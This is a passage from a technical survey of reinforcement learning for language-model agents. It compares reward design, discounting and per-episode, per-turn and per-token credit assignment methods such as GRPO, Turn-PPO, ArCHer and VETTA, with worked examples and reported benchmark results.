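A reward can accidentally depend on something outside the episode. Pu and colleagues' agents ran their own code, and an attempt could crash because another attempt on the same server had used up the memory. A score of 0 would then penalise choices that had nothing to do with the crash. Pu and colleagues removed such episodes before comparing attempts, but kept the 0 when the agent's own code caused the crash. Runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks before they stabilised the server, and comparable runs later reached 73–74%. They could not tell how much of the difference came from false zeros and how much from lost episodes.

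### Rewards that depend on the past

The refund task gives a reward of 1 only if the order ends with exactly one refund. If the database stores each refund as a separate row, its final contents determine the reward. If it stores only a status, "refunded" or "not refunded", one refund and two refunds leave identical databases. The same truthful reply in turn 4 then receives a reward of 1 after one refund and 0 after two. The reward is not a function of the current state and action, so this state fails the test for what a state must contain.

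The repair is to add a record u of the relevant past events, which the environment updates at each step:

uₜ₊₁ = g(uₜ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The pair (s, u) is the new state, and the reward is an ordinary function of that pair and the action. One could always use the full transcript as u, but a much smaller record is usually enough:

| Requirement | What the current database cannot show | Sufficient record |
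|---|---|---|
| Exactly one refund | Whether "refunded" means one refund or two | A count with three values: none, one, more |
| Unrelated records end as they began | What they contained at the start | A copy of the initial database |
| No unrelated record ever changed | Whether the agent changed one and restored it | The copy, and a flag set at the first change |
| No formatting error | Whether an earlier response had one | A flag set at the first error |
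| Bonus for few turns | How many turns have passed | A turn counter |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. An agent that overwrites a customer's address and then restores it satisfies the second requirement and violates the third. A reward that compares two snapshots cannot detect the temporary change, even if a parcel went to the wrong address in the meantime.

A critic needs this repair because, if it receives only the order's status, its prediction is the same before and after a second refund and doesn't mark that refund as a mistake. The failure appears only when the reward arrives at the end. The policy gradient does not need the repair, because it multiplies each term by the return of the whole trajectory, whatever that return depends on.

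An agent with its full history can count its own refund commands but not a refund that a colleague issued before the episode, so u can be partly hidden, like the rest of the state.

### Why the agent rarely sees its reward

In most of these environments, the reward goes to the training software and never enters the model's context. The refund agent that reads "paid" and issues a refund will receive a reward of 0 about 8% of the time, and nothing it reads will show this. AppWorld's tests run after the agent has finished.

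If the agent saw rewards during the episode, they would be observations and would change its belief. Suppose the reward in turn 3 were 1 for a correct refund and 0 for a duplicate, and the software printed it in the context. In turn 4 the agent would know whether the order had already been refunded, and could tell the customer about the mistake. It would also learn to rely on a signal that disappears in deployment, where nobody scores its work. Keeping per-turn rewards out of the context avoids this problem, because they then affect the training update but not the agent's decisions during the episode.

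### Where one reward goes

A single outcome reward R belongs in one place at each level:

| Action | Where the reward goes | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The last token the agent writes in the episode | Token 1,000 |
| Turn | The last turn | Turn 4 |
| Episode | The only action | The whole attempt |

Ren and colleagues use the first rule and give every earlier token a reward of zero. With γ = 1, the return from every earlier decision is then R at either level. If each turn has its own reward, the token-level description places that reward on the turn's last token, as *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does.

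Some training methods instead give R to every response. *PI-Mem* gives it to every call to the model, and *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it to every response in an episode. This is sound as long as R is used only to weight each response's gradient, as in the basic policy gradient without discounting.

The problem changes if the copies count as rewards from the environment. If returns are summed across turns, the refund agent's first turn has a return of 4R, its second 3R and its last R. An episode with n turns has a total reward of nR, so the objective favours long successes. If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time in four turns has an average total reward of 3.6, while one that succeeds half the time in ten turns averages 5.

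Splitting the episode into separate one-turn problems prevents this multiple counting. Chen and colleagues describe a PPO baseline that copies the episode reward to the last token of each response and estimates advantages within each response alone. But the reward for turn 1 then depends on what the agent does in turns 2 to 4, which no record of past turns can include. The expected reward for the same first response also changes whenever training changes the agent's later behaviour, so the one-turn problem has no fixed reward function. Splitting the episode also prevents the method from using the value of the next turn's history to judge the current response.

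Experiments on cutting episodes give mixed results. Wei and colleagues trained search agents with a reward only for the outcome and tested them on seven question-answering datasets. Average accuracy was 43.2% with whole episodes and 33.5% with episodes split into separate turns. Chen and colleagues compared the copied-reward baseline with a version that connected tokens across turns. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the connected version succeeded more often on WebShop (74.8% against 68.7%) but less often on ALFWorld's cleaning tasks (77.4% against 92.5%). The copied-reward figures came from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gaps.

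*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) places the outcome reward on the final turn, so earlier turns receive credit only through the discounted return. The discount therefore determines how much credit they receive.

### Discounting per turn and per token

A reward that arrives m decisions later counts for γᵐ of its full value. In the refund task, three turns follow the first turn, but 999 tokens follow the first token. With γ = 0.99,

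0.99³ ≈ 0.970

0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.000044

The first turn keeps 97% of the reward, while the first token keeps about 0.004%. The share left at the start of each turn is:

| Start of | Discounting per turn | Discounting per token |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 97% | 0.004% |
| Turn 2 | 98% | 0.09% |
| Turn 3 | 99% | 0.7% |
| Turn 4 | 100% | 37% |

Under per-token discounting, the reward halves roughly every 69 tokens. The decision in turn 2 to read the order would receive less than a thousandth of the reward that depends on it.

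The discount can also change which plan is best. Suppose the agent could skip turn 2 and always issue the refund, which would take 800 tokens and succeed 70% of the time. The careful plan takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 94% of the time.

| Discounting | Careful plan | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 per turn | 0.912 | 0.686 |
| 0.99 per token | 0.00004 | 0.00023 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the shortcut has more than five times the value of the careful plan, even though it issues a duplicate refund in 30% of episodes. The shortcut has the higher value at any per-token factor below about 0.9985. Changing the action from a turn to a token while keeping a discount factor below 1 therefore changes the objective, and a perfect algorithm would learn different behaviour.

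A per-token factor of about 0.99997 would leave 97% of the reward at the first token, as 0.99 per turn does. The two objectives would still differ, because per-token discounting penalises long responses and per-turn discounting penalises extra turns. The exact solution is to discount only between turns. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (2024) shows that optimising tokens agrees with optimising complete actions when the factor within an action is 1. When the factor is below 1, the discrepancy grows with the number of tokens in the action. *MARFT* (2025), a method for training several agents together, therefore uses two factors, one for tokens inside an action and another that applies once between environment rewards.

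Chen and colleagues also use separate discount factors, 0.95 per turn and 1 per token, for two sets of advantages that they later combine. The turn factor matters in long tasks. Their ALFWorld episodes can last 50 turns, and discounting a success on the last turn back to the first leaves only 8% of its reward.

Many agent papers avoid the issue by setting γ = 1. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses an undiscounted return with a reward of 0 or 1 at the last step. Wang and Ammanabrolu compared discount factors directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on TextWorld games, using PPO with a per-token discount. With the other listed settings equal, the model won 78% of test games at γ = 1 and 66% at γ = 0.99. Each figure comes from one run and 100 test games, so the size of the gap is uncertain. TextWorld commands are only a few words long, so γ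 = 0.99 could do more harm to agents that write hundreds of tokens per turn.

### All-or-nothing, pass-fraction and per-turn rewards

If the result is graded with M tests, an all-or-nothing reward is 1 when every test passes and 0 otherwise. A pass-fraction reward is the number of tests passed divided by M. Either reward comes at the end of the episode, while per-turn rewards come during it, for instance when a search returns a useful document.

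Suppose the refund task has two tests, one for exactly one refund and one for a truthful reply. The three plans below all tell the truth:

| Plan | All-or-nothing | Pass fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing and say so | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Always issue the refund | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Issue only after "paid" | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Doing nothing earns 0.65 under the pass fraction, because the test for a truthful reply gives half credit for work the agent did not do. A test checking that no unrelated record has changed would have the same effect, since it passes before the agent starts. The pass fraction adds no information here, because every failed attempt passes exactly one test and the reward still has only two values. Partial credit helps distinguish failed attempts only if some of them pass more tests than others.

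Using the fraction of tests passed as the reward can also favour the wrong plan. An agent that always passes nine of ten tests earns 0.9 but never completes the task. An agent that passes all ten in half of its attempts and none in the rest earns only 0.5 on average, even though it completes the task half the time.

Per-turn rewards provide feedback sooner, but someone has to decide what a good turn is. If reading the order earned a bonus each time, an agent with turns to spare could collect it repeatedly by rereading the same cache. Chen and colleagues' dense reward for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, adds 1 when a box enters a target and subtracts 1 when it leaves, so moving a box back and forth earns no net reward.

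Wei and colleagues separated the effect of adding intermediate rewards from the effect of where they are paid. They compared an outcome reward alone, the outcome and intermediate rewards merged into one payment at the end, and the same rewards paid at their own turns. The last two have the same total return, so they differ only in placement. Accuracy was:

| Reward | GRPO, two-turn search | PPO, seven datasets |
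|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0% | 43.2% |
| Merged at the end | 33.5% | 42.9% |
| Paid at each turn | 50.1% | 44.7% |

In the GRPO experiment, both the extra rewards and their placement made a large difference. The agent trained on the outcome alone also scored zero for tool use, so its training failed altogether. The version with per-turn rewards compares several responses from the same point at every turn. With eight responses per turn, a four-turn task would need 8³ = 512 trajectories, so the method does not extend easily to long episodes.

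With PPO, a language model judged each turn, and giving the resulting reward at that turn raised accuracy by only 1.5 points over the outcome reward alone. The share of correctly formatted responses rose from 89.5% to 99.9%, which may account for part of the accuracy gain, since formatting mistakes can prevent a correct answer from counting.

When Wei and colleagues split the episodes into separate turns and used the per-turn rewards, average accuracy fell to 29.3%. Agents trained this way often earned high intermediate rewards but low outcome rewards. When turns are separated, a response can earn its own reward without helping the agent reach the right answer.

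### More attempts instead of denser rewards

Pu and colleagues argue that partial credit mostly compensates for too few attempts. GRPO compares the attempts at a task with one another, so a group in which all attempts receive the same reward has no effect on the policy. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

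1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Signal coverage is the probability that a group of attempts at the same task includes both successes and failures. For a hard task, where each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05, coverage is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Coverage is just as low for an easy task with p = 0.95 and the same number of attempts, so an all-or-nothing reward also gives little signal once the agent has mastered most of its tasks.

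High coverage does not guarantee a useful signal. The best plan in the refund task still fails 6% of the time because of the cache. If each attempt began from a freshly drawn state, 39% of groups of eight attempts would contain both outcomes, even though an agent following this plan would have nothing left to improve.

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, an earlier AppWorld paper, used the fraction of tests passed as the reward and dropped the hardest training tasks. Pu and colleagues' method, CANOPY, keeps those tasks and makes 32 attempts at each one, with an all-or-nothing reward. It makes only one update per batch of attempts and adds a penalty for drifting from the original model.

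Training Qwen3-14B on AppWorld's 90 training tasks for 90 steps took 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours. On the standard test tasks, the average success rate over four runs rose from 22.8% to 79.5% with a limit of 50 turns. With 100 turns and a longer context, the trained model reached 83.2%, compared with 32.4% for the original. With the same larger limits, the trained model scored 66.1% and the original 19.7% on a harder test set that included unfamiliar applications. A single run submitted in February 2026 scored 86.9% on the standard set and 67.6% on the harder one, and reached the top of the public leaderboard.

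Further experiments changed one part of the method at a time. The scores are for the standard test tasks with the 50-turn limit:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% |
| Pass-fraction reward | 77.7% |
| Each episode weighted equally, whatever its length | 74.1% |
| Hardest training tasks removed | 73.5% |
| No penalty for drifting from the original model | 72.5% |
| 8 attempts per task | 63.1% |
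| Two updates per batch | 62.1% |

Partial credit did not help when the agent made 32 attempts per task, but Pu and colleagues treat the 1.8-point loss as only suggestive because they trained each version once. The version with eight attempts lost 16.4 points, but it also had only a quarter of the training data. Eight attempts on four times as many tasks, or for four times as many steps, would have been a fairer comparison.

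The experiments also don't test eight attempts with a pass-fraction reward, the combination that matters most to the argument. If partial credit compensates for too few attempts, it should recover much of the loss in that setting. The results show that AppWorld agents can do without partial credit when they make many attempts, but they don't show that more attempts are a better use of computing power.

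On software repair, the same approach raised Qwen3.5-9B from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and to 50.2% with a larger budget at test time. Pu and colleagues made 16 attempts per task because each one used more resources, and did not repeat the experiments that changed one part at a time. Failed attempts could receive different rewards: 0 for a wrong patch and −0.2 for no usable patch. A group with no successes could therefore still produce a signal if only some of its attempts produced a usable patch.

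### When denser rewards help

Wang and Ammanabrolu reached nearly the opposite conclusion about software tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming problems, and measured the average share of tests passed:

| Reward | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| No training | 4% |
| All-or-nothing | 4.2% |
| Pass fraction | 22% |
| Judged by CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Judged by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

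In the last two rows, a language model wrote the tests that determined the reward. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that fine-grained rewards from real tests are essential for complex tasks.

Their setup used only four attempts per task, so it had the weakness that Pu and colleagues describe. A model that passes 4% of tests on average can fully solve at most 4% of tasks, so four attempts would give coverage of at most 15%. Most groups would have contained only failures, and reaching 80% coverage would have taken about 40 attempts. The measure also favours the pass-fraction reward, because that reward trains the model on the same quantity. The all-or-nothing reward clearly taught this model almost nothing, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 25 test problems.

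More frequent rewards did not always help in their TextWorld experiments. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model won 29% of games. RLOO, in the last column, compares each attempt with the average of the others:

| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The intermediate density left PPO no better than the untrained model, while RLOO gained 20 points from it.

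Chen and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the algorithm. In Sokoban, changing from a success-only reward to the dense one raised GRPO's success rate from 28.7% to 60.9% with eight attempts per puzzle. It lowered the rate for GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from repeated states, from 63.8% to 47.7%. Turn-PPO hardly changed, at 78.1% and 78.7%. GRPO's large gain fits the argument about coverage, but Turn-PPO, whose critic estimates values turn by turn, did better than GRPO under either reward.

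These results are compatible with CANOPY's if partial credit matters most when groups are small and successes are rare. In that case, the pass fraction is a reasonable reward if the test suite is reliable, although an agent can still learn to settle for partial success. Using more attempts avoids that risk, but the number needed rises quickly as tasks become harder. Reaching 80% coverage takes about 32 attempts at p = 0.05, 160 at p = 0.01 and 1,600 at p = 0.001. If the agent never succeeds, no number of attempts is enough, and the training signal has to come from partial credit, demonstrations or easier tasks.

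## Estimating credit for episodes, turns and tokens

A final success or failure was enough to train agents in AppWorld, but it is one number for an episode that can contain thousands of tokens. The training algorithm has to turn that number into an advantage for every token the agent wrote. It can give every token the same advantage, estimate one advantage per turn, or estimate one per token.

A single refund episode shows how these choices differ. The agent finds the customer, reads "paid", issues the refund and tells the customer the truth. No earlier refund existed, so the reward is 1. The agent is only partly trained and succeeds in about 60% of its attempts.

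### One advantage per episode

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs the agent several times on the same task and compares the rewards. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the successful episode belongs to a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives

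success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Every token receives the advantage of its episode. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to agents with several turns. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which would change the two numbers to +1.5 and −0.5.

All 1,000 tokens of the successful attempt get +1.73, including the command that read the order and any unnecessary pleasantries in the reply. If one of the failed attempts went equally well until turn 4, when the agent misinformed the customer, its correct lookup and refund commands still get −0.58, the same as the false reply.

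Comparing attempts removes part of this error. If all four attempts have the same first turn, its four contributions cancel and the update does not change that turn. If the agent read the order in the success and in one failure, the command that read it gets a net +1.15. But a pleasantry that happened to appear only in the success gets +1.73, more than the useful command, and it takes more attempts to tell the two apart.

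The group average is also a noisy baseline. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, about 15% of groups of four will contain exactly one success. The average in those groups is 0.25, which makes the success look more exceptional than it was. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes even more weight. If a fraction p of the group succeeds, each success gets a credit of √((1 − p)/p), so a single success among 16 attempts gets +3.87.

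Most of this shared credit goes to reasoning. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* reports that the environment executed 7.3% of the tokens in a 3-billion-parameter model's responses in WebShop and 3.9% in Sokoban. With PPO, giving less weight to reasoning tokens and more to commands about which a reference model was uncertain raised strict success on WebShop from 22.7% to 36.7%. Reasoning still deserves some credit because it can determine the command.

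### Collapse under whole-episode training

Wang and colleagues studied what happens when training optimises whole trajectories for many rounds. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on three small games and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop. The games were Sokoban; Bandit, a single choice between two uncertain payoffs; and Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid and its moves have random results.

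Success in the games rose and then collapsed. Early responses in Bandit contained varied reasoning about the options, while late ones repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap". Training reinforces reasoning that happened to earn a reward, and the next attempts repeat it, so there is less variety within the group to compare.

With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards within groups fell sharply around step 40, well before the average reward collapsed around step 90. Training usually did not recover after a sudden spike in the size of the gradient.

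PPO uses a critic, a learned model that predicts the return, so it can give different tokens different advantages. PPO training collapsed later than GRPO training on Bandit and Sokoban. GRPO was steadier on Frozen Lake, probably because that game's random moves make the return hard to predict. Both methods succeeded on WebShop.

These results do not show that shared credit causes the collapse. Training also collapsed on Bandit, which has only one turn and so no other turns to share credit with. Wang and colleagues also countered the collapse without changing the credit rule, by keeping only the tasks on which rewards varied most between attempts. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the tasks postponed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it.

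Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give further reason for doubt. Their standard GRPO runs collapsed after about 160 steps, but training was stable when they ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much since the agent wrote them, even though every token in an episode still received the same advantage. VAPO, which uses a critic, also collapsed.

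### One advantage per turn

A critic can distinguish between turns by predicting the return before each one. Suppose it predicts 0.6 before turn 1, 0.6 before turn 2, 0.8 before turn 3 and 0.9 before turn 4. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, starts with the changes in these predictions:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

The value after the episode ends is 0. With γ = 1, the four changes are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, where the last is the reward of 1 minus the prediction of 0.9. GAE then works backwards from the last turn:

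Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much each turn also receives from later changes.

| Turn | Value before the turn | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.9 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the customer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 2. Read the order | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 4. Reply | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

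At λ = 0, a turn gets credit only for the change in expected return that it caused. Finding the customer gets no credit, because the critic's value estimate already accounted for that success. The turn was necessary but no better than usual. At λ = 1, each turn also gets credit for the later changes, so its total is the final return minus the value estimated before the turn.

The difference is larger when the episode fails. Suppose the first three turns are identical but the agent lies in its reply. The last change is then 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. At λ = 0, only turn 4 has a negative advantage, and the earlier turns keep their advantages of 0, 0.2 and 0.1. At λ = 1, the four advantages are −0.6, −0.6, −0.8 and −0.9, so the turns are penalised almost as uniformly as under GRPO.

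A low λ depends on an accurate critic. If the true value before turn 3 were 0.7, the correct changes for turns 2 and 3 in the successful episode would be 0.1 and 0.2. Because the critic predicts 0.8, the changes become 0.2 and 0.1, and the lookup gets credit for part of what the refund achieved. At λ = 1, the same error lowers the advantage of turn 3 from 0.3 to 0.2 but leaves turn 2 at 0.4. However, a high λ makes the estimates noisier, because each turn's advantage then includes the effects of luck and mistakes in all later turns.

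Even with a perfect critic, the change in value can partly reflect luck. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the change equals the true advantage if the response determines the reward and the next history. If the environment's reply is random, the two are equal only on average. Under the best plan for the refund task, reading the order raises the value if the tool shows "refunded" and lowers it slightly if it shows "paid", even though the agent's action is the same.

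With γ = 1, the changes add up to the return minus the first prediction, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Ma and colleagues' training method, FACTOR, uses this property to divide an episode's advantage among its turns, replacing the first prediction with the baseline used for the whole episode. With the group average of 0.25 as the baseline and no division by the standard deviation, the episode's advantage is 0.75, and the turns get 0.35, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. These shares add up to the episode's advantage however poor the critic is. But turn 1 now gets the most credit, only because the group average is a lower estimate of the chance of success than the critic's first prediction.

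The number of tokens in a turn also matters. If the loss averages over all tokens, a turn's total weight is its advantage multiplied by its length:

| Turn | Advantage, λ = 0 | Tokens | Advantage × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 200 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 400 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

Ma and colleagues treat this as a distortion and average within each turn first, so that turns with equal advantages get equal weight. This departs from the exact policy gradient, which sums a turn's token terms, but it may still train better. The products in the table do not measure the size of the update, because token gradients point in different directions and a token the policy was almost certain to choose contributes very little.

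### One advantage per token

The same recursion works with the 1,000 generated tokens as steps, but the environment's text complicates it. Token 500 ends turn 2, and the next token in the transcript belongs to the tool's reply. Hou and colleagues argue that predicting a value there adds noise, because the model did not generate that text. They connect token 500 directly to token 501, the first token of turn 3. The tool's reply still affects the calculation, because it is part of the critic's input when predicting the value before token 501.

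In the refund episode, suppose the value stays at 0.6 until token 401, where the agent commits to reading the order, and is 0.78 afterwards. The tool's reply then raises it to 0.8. At λ = 0, token 401 gets an advantage of 0.18, token 500 gets 0.02 and the other 198 tokens of the turn get zero. The turn's total is still 0.2, but most of it now goes to the token that raised the value most. Credit for the reply's effect goes to whichever token ends the turn, usually an end marker.

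At λ = 1, the advantages no longer single out the token that made the decision. Tokens 301 to 401 all get 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and tokens 402 to 500 get 1 − 0.78 = 0.22, so the critic lowers the advantage only for tokens after the decision.

A lower λ is hard to use with so many steps. With λ = 0.95, a change in value counts for 86% of its size three turns earlier, but for only 0.6% a hundred tokens earlier. Li and colleagues report in their Turn-PPO paper that token-level PPO needs both γ and λ to stay at 1. Hou and colleagues instead adjust λ to the length of the sequence:

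λ = 1 − 1/(1.5 l)

where l is the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens λ is about 0.9993, so a change at the last token still counts for about half of its size at the first.

Token-level credit also needs a critic that has learned to predict returns, which takes time. Bai and colleagues started their critic from the same weights as the policy, without separate training. They measured its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant guess, and negative for worse ones. When the policy began to learn from the critic at step 10, explained variance was about −5 on maths problems that the agent could solve with Python. It reached 0 around step 36 and 0.4 by step 200.

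The agent's results followed the same pattern. At step 100, it scored 6.0 percentage points below an agent trained with GRPO, but by step 500 it was 1.4 points ahead. On maths without tools, GRPO led for most of training and was still 1.7 points ahead at step 500. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because a single response gives the critic less structure to use. Their method uses group comparisons until the critic is accurate enough, then switches to token-level GAE. Hou and colleagues train the critic on a large amount of data beforehand.

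### ArCHer's two levels

Estimating values by turn does not prevent an algorithm from training the policy by token. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, separated the two in an early design for language agents. The upper level learns an action value Q for each complete response and a value V for each history. It moves them towards these targets:

Q(hₜ, aₜ) → rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁)

V(hₜ) → the average of Q(hₜ, a) over responses a that the policy would write

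At the lower level, each response is a short episode. Its tokens are the actions, and Q − V is the reward at the end. If reading the order has Q = 0.8 and V = 0.6, the lower level receives a reward of 0.2 when turn 2 ends, before the outcome of the refund is known. In the basic version, all 200 tokens of the turn get this 0.2. An optional second baseline predicts the reward from the partial response, so different tokens can get different credit.

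Zhou and colleagues also compare how far errors can accumulate. If a response has at most L tokens, their upper bound on the squared error of the advantage is γ√L times as large for a token-level critic as for a turn-level one. With γ = 0.95, the factor is 7.6 for responses of 64 tokens and 19 for responses of 400. These are worst-case bounds and may be far from a real critic's errors.

In the experiments, a small GPT-2 model learned games such as Twenty Questions, in which it had to identify a hidden word from a set of 157. Token-level PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The paper bases its claim of a hundredfold gain in efficiency on this comparison, but only part of the gain can come from the turn-level critic, because ArCHer also learns from old episodes, which PPO discards. In another game, training became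 unstable when Zhou and colleagues limited ArCHer to the latest 48 episodes.

### Turn-PPO

Li and colleagues kept PPO's usual training loop, which collects fresh episodes for each update, but estimated advantages per turn instead of per token. Their critic predicts one value per turn, at the last token before the model responds, and the resulting advantage applies to the whole response.

Li and colleagues argue against a token-level critic because it trains on two kinds of transition. Most tokens only extend the response, but the last token of a turn also brings in the environment's reply. In their view, a critic trained on both kinds learns an average that fits neither well, which makes its advantage estimates less accurate.

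This argument is weaker for the version of token-level PPO that they recommend. With γ and λ both at 1, the critic's training target at every token is the final return. No target depends on the value at the next token, so mixing two kinds of transition cannot distort the targets. Fitting a thousand predictions may still be harder than fitting four, especially if the correct value jumps whenever a tool replies. Turn-level estimation also makes lower values of γ and λ usable, and Li and colleagues found that γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 worked well.

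They tested the methods on WebShop and Sokoban. The figures are average rewards, on a different scale for each environment:

| Environment | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no thinking | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
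| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO has the highest figure in every row, but its lead over token-level PPO on WebShop is at most 0.03. The gains on Sokoban are much larger, at 19% and 29%. Using a critic made the clearest difference, since GRPO, which has no critic, crashed in three of the five settings and neither form of PPO did.

Li and colleagues tried three fixes for GRPO in the WebShop setting where it crashed. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation, removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, and used more tasks with fewer attempts at each. The first two changes made almost no difference, and the third only delayed the crash. They conclude that GRPO crashed because it gives all turns the same advantage and because group comparisons are noisy. The stable GRPO runs by Hou and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the rule limiting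 each update was too weak.

The table also does not isolate the effect of the critic, since the methods differ in more than their advantage estimates. On WebShop, GRPO and PPO both used 256 episodes per round, but GRPO spread them over 16 tasks and PPO over 256. Turn-PPO also limits updates for whole responses, while token-level PPO limits them for single tokens.

### VETTA's combination

A turn-level advantage says nothing about which part of a response mattered. *VETTA* therefore adds differences between tokens to it. The critic has two outputs, one trained to predict a value for each turn and the other a value for each token. Chen and colleagues run GAE separately on each, then combine the results for token j of turn k:

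A(k, j) = A_turn(k) + α (A_token(k, j) − the average of A_token over turn k)

Subtracting the average (centring) makes the token terms sum to zero within each response, so the response's average advantage equals the turn advantage. The coefficient α scales the differences between tokens.

Take a response of three tokens from a successful episode, with a turn advantage of 0.2. Suppose the token-level values before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With γ = λ = 1 for tokens, as in VETTA, the token advantages are the return of 1 minus these values:

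| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token advantage | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| After centring | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Combined, α = 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Plain addition, α = 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Adding the two advantages directly raises the response's average from 0.2 to 0.5, because the episode's success is counted in both. Centring removes this double counting.

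Centring also removes the outcome from the token part. If the same response had led to failure, the token advantages would have been −0.5, −0.7 and −0.9, and centring would again have given +0.2, 0 and −0.2, so the token part depends only on the critic's predictions. It is higher for tokens written before the predicted value rose than for tokens written afterwards. In turn 2 of the refund episode, the centred terms would be about +0.09 for tokens 301 to 401 and −0.09 for the rest. The hundred tokens before the decision would get the same bonus as the decision. Chen and colleagues therefore caution that these differences do not show what would have happened if the model had written another token.

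Before *VETTA*, *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined turn and token advantages, using a single critic for vision-language models with about 3 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues added centring and a separate training target for each level.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA completed 95.5% of tasks in ALFWorld and 76.0% in WebShop. Turn-PPO was close behind in ALFWorld with 94.3%. The success rates in two other environments, Sokoban and the simulated science tasks of ScienceWorld, were:

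| Environment | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, success-only reward | 35.4% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
| Sokoban, dense reward | 29.2% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| ScienceWorld | 40.6% | 50.7% | 52.2% |

Most of the improvement over token-level PPO in these environments came with the move to turns, and the token differences added between 1.5 and 6.8 points.

VETTA also used a much smaller critic than usual, keeping only the first two of the 28 layers in the text models. This cut the time spent on the critic by 87% in ALFWorld and 91% in WebShop. In runs comparing critics of different depths, the two-layer critic gave higher success rates than the full one.

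To test the combination rule, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop with different advantages:

| Advantage used for the policy | Critic outputs trained | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Turn plus centred token differences | Both | 72.8% |
| Turn plus token, plain addition | Both | 55.0% |
| Token only | Both | 67.4% |
| Turn only | Both | 59.8% |
| Token only | Token | 44.8% |
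| Turn only | Turn | 68.0% |

Centring accounts for the 17.8-point difference between the first two rows. But both rows used α = 3, which also triples the part of the token advantage that every token shares. In the three-token example, plain addition with α = 3 would raise the response's average to 1.1, more than five times the turn advantage. A smaller α might have done less harm, but the experiment did not include one.

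The best alternative in the table, a turn-level critic with no token output, is also the simplest, and it came within 4.8 points of the full method. Each row is one trained model with one test run, so a gap of that size could be partly chance. Raising α from 1 to 3 had a larger effect, increasing VETTA's success on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but reducing it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%. Chen and colleagues chose a different α for some environments, and neither form of PPO has a comparable setting.

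### Turns or tokens?

The two papers' results on WebShop conflict. Li and colleagues found Turn-PPO slightly ahead of token-level PPO with every model. Chen and colleagues found token-level PPO slightly ahead with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and clearly ahead with a 7-billion-parameter one, where it completed 74.8% of tasks.

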